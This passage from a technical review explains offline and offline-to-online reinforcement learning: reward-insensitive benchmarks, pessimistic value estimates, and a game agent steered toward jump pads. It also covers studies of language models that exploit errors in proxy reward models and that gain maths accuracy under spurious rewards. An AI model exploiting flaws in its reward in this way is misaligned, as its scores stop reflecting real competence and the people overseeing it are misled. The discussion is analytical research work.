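| Hopper medium, ATAC | 88.1 | 91.5 | 11.8 | −3.4 |

ATAC has the same bias score on HalfCheetah's medium and medium-expert data, but the sign of the reward matters five times as much on the medium-expert data. On the random data, ATAC and CQL have nearly the same bias score, although ATAC's behaviour does not depend on the reward and CQL's follows it in both directions.

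The Δ values in the table are probably too small, because Li and colleagues chose their settings by the true score. An unstable algorithm can also produce a large Δ if one of its two runs collapses. The zero-reward run and the policy's actual movement help distinguish such a collapse from a real response.

### Tests that depend on the reward

A benchmark on which the reward hardly matters can't show which of two learned rewards is better. Shin and colleagues point out that online imitation learning had already had the same problem, since a reward of +1 or −1 at every step was often enough to imitate a trained policy. They say the reward does matter when the offline data is highly varied or covers several tasks. They kept the existing benchmarks on which a trivial reward clearly hurt performance and added new ones with more open-ended goals.

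In one of the new tasks, a small robot moves through a maze between randomly chosen points on a five-by-three grid. The person labelling the clips wants it to circle the maze counter-clockwise. None of the recorded segments contains a complete circuit, so a policy has to join pieces of different journeys rather than copy one segment, and only the reward indicates which pieces to join. In Shin and colleagues' demonstration, the policy learned to keep circling from a small number of human comparisons.

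ExORL tests dependence on the reward in another way, by using the same recordings for several tasks. Behaviour cloning produces the same policy for every task, and no single policy can do well at both running forward and running backward. Yarats and colleagues claim only that their datasets pose a different challenge from data collected for one task, not that they make a better benchmark.

Newer data don't necessarily remove the problem: cloning scores well on Minari's lowest-skill Hopper data. Safety benchmarks can also hide it. The specialised algorithms in the Safety-Gymnasium comparison ran at three cost limits, but their published costs are averages over all three. An algorithm that adjusted its behaviour to the limit could have the same average as one that behaved the same way at every limit, so readers would need the separate results to tell them apart.

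Li and colleagues recommend evaluating offline algorithms with wrong rewards as well as the true one, to see how much of an algorithm's performance comes from the reward and how much from staying inside the data. But if a policy keeps its behaviour under a negated reward, a single dataset isn't enough to tell whether the data lacks an alternative or the constraint outweighs the reward. Varying the amount of alternative behaviour in the data would help. If the policy changes as soon as a little of it appears, the alternative was missing, but if the policy changes only when there is a lot, the constraint was outweighing the reward. Yarats and colleagues came close to this test on Cheetah when they mixed different shares of exploratory data into recordings of forward running and then rewarded running backward.

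## 2020 to 2026: adding new trials after offline training

Yarats and colleagues added the missing behaviour to their dataset before training. Offline-to-online training can add it later, because the policy first learns from recordings and then from its own trials.

New trials can remove an inherited behaviour because they can include an alternative that nobody recorded and show its actual return. For the hopper whose reward is −1 per step, hopping forever was worth −100, while a fall was worth −181.8 as long as the algorithm valued the unknown at −200. When the robot really falls, the episode ends and the fall is worth −18.2. Once the algorithm has learned this, it values falling well above hopping.

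*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a pessimistic policy avoids regions with little data, even if their true value is high. An algorithm that moves from recorded data to new trials has to start exploring those regions without losing what it has learned.

### Relaxing the pessimism

AWAC, an algorithm from 2020, trains its policy by the same weighted cloning as IQL, with 1/λ in the role of β, but draws its examples from a buffer that starts as the offline dataset and takes in every new trial. AWAC has no separate model of the behaviour policy to update, so its constraint keeps the policy close to the buffer's current contents and changes as trials are added.

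In the one-decision example, with λ = 1 and a penalty of 1 on hopping, offline training leaves the policy hopping 97.3% of the time. If each later round trains only on trials from the previous round's policy, the odds of hopping shrink by a factor of *e* per round, and four rounds bring hopping down to 40%. If half of every training batch still comes from the old recordings, hopping instead settles at about 56%.

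Cal-QL (2023) changes how far the pessimism can go. CQL pushes down the values of actions that the policy favours, and Cal-QL puts a floor under that push:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[\max\{Q(s,a),\,V^{\mu}(s)\}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

*V*<sup>μ</sup>(*s*) is the return that the recorded behaviour obtained from state *s*. Once an action's value is below it, lowering the value further doesn't change the maximum, so the downward push stops. For the penalised hopper, the floor is −100. An unrecorded fall would then have roughly the same value as hopping, instead of a value 82 lower, and a single informative trial could determine which one the agent prefers.

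The floor was meant for a different problem, the loss of good behaviour during fine-tuning. Under the true reward, hopping at a speed of 2 is worth 300 and standing is worth 100. If CQL has pushed its estimate for hopping down to 50, and new trials then correct its estimate for standing to 100, the policy will stop hopping even though hopping is worth more. So a robot that drops its old behaviour early in online training may be reacting to badly scaled values rather than to a penalty. A control run with the true reward would help distinguish these two causes.

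One can also remove the constraint entirely. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) trains with TD3+BC offline and drops the cloning term when the trials begin, though some earlier work keeps it. In the long hopping task, the normalised gain from skipping one hop was about 0.025, far too little to outweigh a cloning penalty of 0.98. Without that penalty, even this small gain favours skipping the hop. The Q-values for unfamiliar torques are still guesses when the trials begin, but the robot can now test them.

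Even without a constraint on the policy, the old value estimates may slow its improvement. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains only a policy offline and starts a new critic, the network that estimates Q, when the trials begin. In its experiments, the new critic's values rose quickly, whereas those of a critic carried over from offline training stayed low and were less accurate for the current policy. The paper's explanation, which is partly an assumption, is that low returns from poor trajectories in the data spread backwards through the Bellman updates. With this method, a penalty on a recorded behaviour would presumably have no effect before the trials, because a policy trained without a critic has no value estimates with which to improve on the recordings.

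Other methods keep the offline critic and add to it. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a second value function, which it trains on a first batch of new trials before fine-tuning starts. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents HiP3, which keeps several policies with different degrees of pessimism and chooses among them in each state.

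No single fine-tuning design works best in every case. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, argue that fine-tuning should preserve the pretrained policy or the dataset, whichever is better, while leaving the learner able to change. The results matched their predictions in 45 of 63 cases and were the opposite in only three. This advice is hard to apply when the reward is negated, because both the policy and the data may be bad by that reward, leaving little worth preserving.

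### When the alternative almost never happens

All of this assumes that the policy sometimes tries the alternative. Offline training can make that very unlikely. Suppose that escaping the penalty takes three particular actions in a row from the start of an episode, and that the policy takes each with probability 0.1. The whole sequence then occurs in one episode in a thousand, and the chance that 1,000 episodes contain no example is

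$$(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

More than a third of such training runs would end without a single reward for the alternative. It takes about 3,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

One example may not be enough either. Let the policy choose the alternative with probability π = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−θ</sup>), where θ is the number that training adjusts, and let Δ be the alternative's advantage in reward. The average gradient is

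$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta$$

At π = 0.5 this is 0.25Δ, and at π = 0.001 it is about 0.001Δ, so learning starts about 250 times more slowly. A replay buffer helps because the algorithm can reuse a lucky trial many times instead of discarding it after learning from it once.

A harsher penalty doesn't produce the first trial without hopping any sooner if the algorithm compares each trial with its batch average. When every trial in the batch contains the same hopping and receives the same penalty, each one is exactly average, so the update is zero.

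### Steering a game-playing agent left or right

*Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem in a commercial video game, *Bleeding Edge*. A player starts at one of four points on a small island and has to reach one of three jump pads, which takes about ten seconds. The researchers wanted one agent that always used the left pad and another that always used the right. The agents saw only the screen, and an agent acting at random never reached a pad.

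The researchers first trained a network to imitate 9,875 hours of human play. It reached one of the three pads in 56% of runs, most often the middle one. Training it further to imitate 300 selected runs, 100 for each pad, raised this to 89% and made it reach the three pads more evenly.

Next, a program ranked 1,000 of the agent's own runs. It placed runs that reached the chosen pad first, runs that reached another pad second, and runs that reached no pad last, and it preferred shorter runs. A second network learned to predict these rankings, and its output served as the reward for 9,600 new episodes, about a day of play. The updates changed only the last part of the agent's network. They used REINFORCE, which makes the actions in an episode more likely in proportion to the episode's reward.

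Steering left worked but took most of the day, and steering right reached only about 40% in the same time. The tasks look equally hard, so Jelley and colleagues checked where the successful runs had begun. Runs to the left pad had started fairly evenly from all four points, but only 1% of runs to the right pad had started from the two points on the right-hand side.

If about 30% of all runs reached the right pad before online training, that 1% amounts to three runs in a thousand. A batch of 16 episodes would then have had roughly a 5% chance of containing at least one such run. The final success rate fits this account, since an agent that learned to go right only from the left-hand starts could not exceed 50%. The reward also gave some credit for the wrong pad, which may have made things worse, since an agent starting on the right could improve its score by reaching that pad more reliably.

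Imitating the 300 selected runs made the agent's behaviour somewhat less varied. When Jelley and colleagues skipped that stage and steered the original imitator, the results for left and right were more alike, but training was slower and the final success rates were lower.

Cloning the best fifth of the 1,000 ranked runs before online training worked better. The agent then learned to reach the right pad almost every time, with the same number of new episodes. By the estimate above, only about three of those 1,000 runs reached the right pad from the right-hand side, so the agent must have generalised from other starting points. It had probably already learned a general behaviour of heading for that pad, and the extra cloning made that behaviour more common.

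The study used imitation without pessimism, and the wrong pads earned less reward rather than a heavy penalty. It still shows how a behaviour can persist through thousands of new trials even when the reward correctly ranks the alternative higher.

### A cautious start and a faulty reward

If the reward has errors, new trials can also go wrong when the policy does respond to it, because the policy can learn to exploit those errors. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that offline pessimism made this exploitation worse in a language model. Pessimism is supposed to reduce it, since a policy close to familiar behaviour should find fewer errors to exploit.

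They trained Qwen3-14B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers in which people or a program marked one as better. Its coefficient β has the same role as α in the hopping example, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. They then trained each version online on maths questions, using the average score of three smaller reward models as the reward, and compared that score with the share of correct answers.

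Their measure of damage starts from a gap between the two, each divided by its initial value:

$$\mathcal{G}(t) = \frac{\bar r_{\text{proxy}}(t)}{|\bar r_{\text{proxy}}(0)|+\varepsilon} - \frac{\bar r_{\text{true}}(t)}{|\bar r_{\text{true}}(0)|+\varepsilon}$$

The proxy is the reward models' score, the true reward is accuracy, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The total damage is the area under the positive parts of this curve.

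| Offline β | Total damage | Disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The table seems to show that caution backfires, but β also enters the online stage. There, the training charges the model for departing from its DPO checkpoint, by the average squared difference in log-probability times a KL coefficient:

$$\kappa(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{Q + \varepsilon}$$

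*Q* is a percentile of the size of those differences in the current batch. The online penalty for the same amount of drift was therefore 7.7 times as strong for the most conservative version as for the least conservative one. A stronger penalty would normally reduce exploitation, so it isn't an obvious explanation for the result. But the experiment changes both conservatism and penalty strength, so it can't show which mattered. Running all three versions with the same κ would settle that.

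The measurements have worse problems. The gap was negative for most of the training, which by the formula means that accuracy had risen more than the proxy score, relative to the start. Sahoo and colleagues interpreted it the opposite way, as the proxy overestimating performance. For the smallest β, the gap reached about −3 million. A number that large probably comes from dividing by a starting value at or near zero, in which case the totals in the table may not be on a common scale.

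The paper also reports results for only three values of β, all from one model family, and no repeated runs. Three unrelated numbers fall in increasing order one time in six by chance, so its perfect rank correlation is weak evidence.

The proposed mechanism is that a larger β narrows the range of answers, which then exposes errors in the reward models. But entropy, a measure of how varied the outputs are, was almost the same for all three versions, at 0.81 to 0.82. The derivation in the paper's appendix also implies that entropy should rise or stay level as β grows, which contradicts the proposition it is meant to prove. Answers from the most conservative version were closer to the reward models' training data, which fits the usual argument for caution, but the reward models' scores for those answers differed more from one another.

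There is little evidence yet for the hypothesis that conservative training amplifies exploitation. A weaker claim, which doesn't depend on these data, is that a policy that ignored its reward offline may begin to follow it, including any errors in it, once new trials start, and that the policy's good behaviour offline is no evidence that the reward was right.

### Language models that improved under random rewards

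In 2025, language models produced a result that looks much like the hopper's. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths questions with several rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, started at 49.4% and rose as follows:

| Reward for an answer | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
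| It is correct | 29.1 |
| It matches the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| It matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| It puts something in the required answer box | 13.8 |

This training was online. The model wrote new answers throughout and received rewards for them, with no fixed dataset and no pessimism about unrecorded actions. The result parallels the offline effect but is not an instance of it. In both cases, behaviour present before the reward was introduced accounts for much of the final score.

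One such behaviour in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing Python code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers included code. It got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

A random reward can do this because of a detail of GRPO, the training algorithm. GRPO compares each answer with others to the same question, so random rewards push equally up and down on average. But it also clips its updates, which removes the incentive to change a word's probability by more than about 20% of its old value. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a word with probability 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit acts and the word's probability drifts upward. At a probability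 of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and both can act. Clipping therefore favours what the model already tends to do. When Shao and colleagues removed it, random rewards no longer helped reliably, and performance rose or fell by chance from run to run. Their paper initially left the mechanism open, but the February 2026 revision gives clipping as the explanation.

Wu and colleagues dispute this account of what the drift brings out. They conclude that the same model had seen the MATH-500 problems during its original training and that random rewards help it retrieve memorised answers. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark released after the model, its rate was 0%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues for memorisation.

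The starting score was probably too low as well. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post from the same project as the original experiments, reports that an irrelevant prompt alone improved the model's MATH-500 result by 19.4%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that a claim of better reasoning should at least require a larger gain than ordinary prompting achieves without training, for example by showing the model a few worked examples. Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent gain only brought the model up to the score it already reached without its chat template, the fixed text placed around each question.

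The other main reply concerns the choice of model. Shao and colleagues tested ten models and found that spurious rewards almost never helped those outside the Qwen family, and they advise researchers not to rely on Qwen alone. But *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports an increase from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% in a version of OLMo-2, a non-Qwen model, after training with coin-toss rewards on questions made of random tokens. The gain depended on keeping a written instruction to solve a maths problem. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Memorised training questions can't directly explain these results, because the questions were gibberish, and neither can anything peculiar to Qwen.

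Clipping is also in doubt as an explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that under random rewards, clipping mainly changes how varied the outputs are. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) compares the explanations and considers the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

None of the rewards in the table is a true counterpart of the hopper's negated reward. Even the reward for wrong answers used each question's most common wrong answer, which was often close to the right one. Wu and colleagues tested a closer counterpart. They generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised, scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its accuracy, and trained on 1 minus that score. Performance collapsed quickly under this inverted reward. Random rewards gave unstable results on these problems, and only the correct reward produced steady improvement.

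The hopper kept hopping under a reversed reward, but the language model stopped calculating. A likely reason is that the model's own attempts included better and worse answers from the start, so the reversed reward could always reinforce alternatives to calculating.
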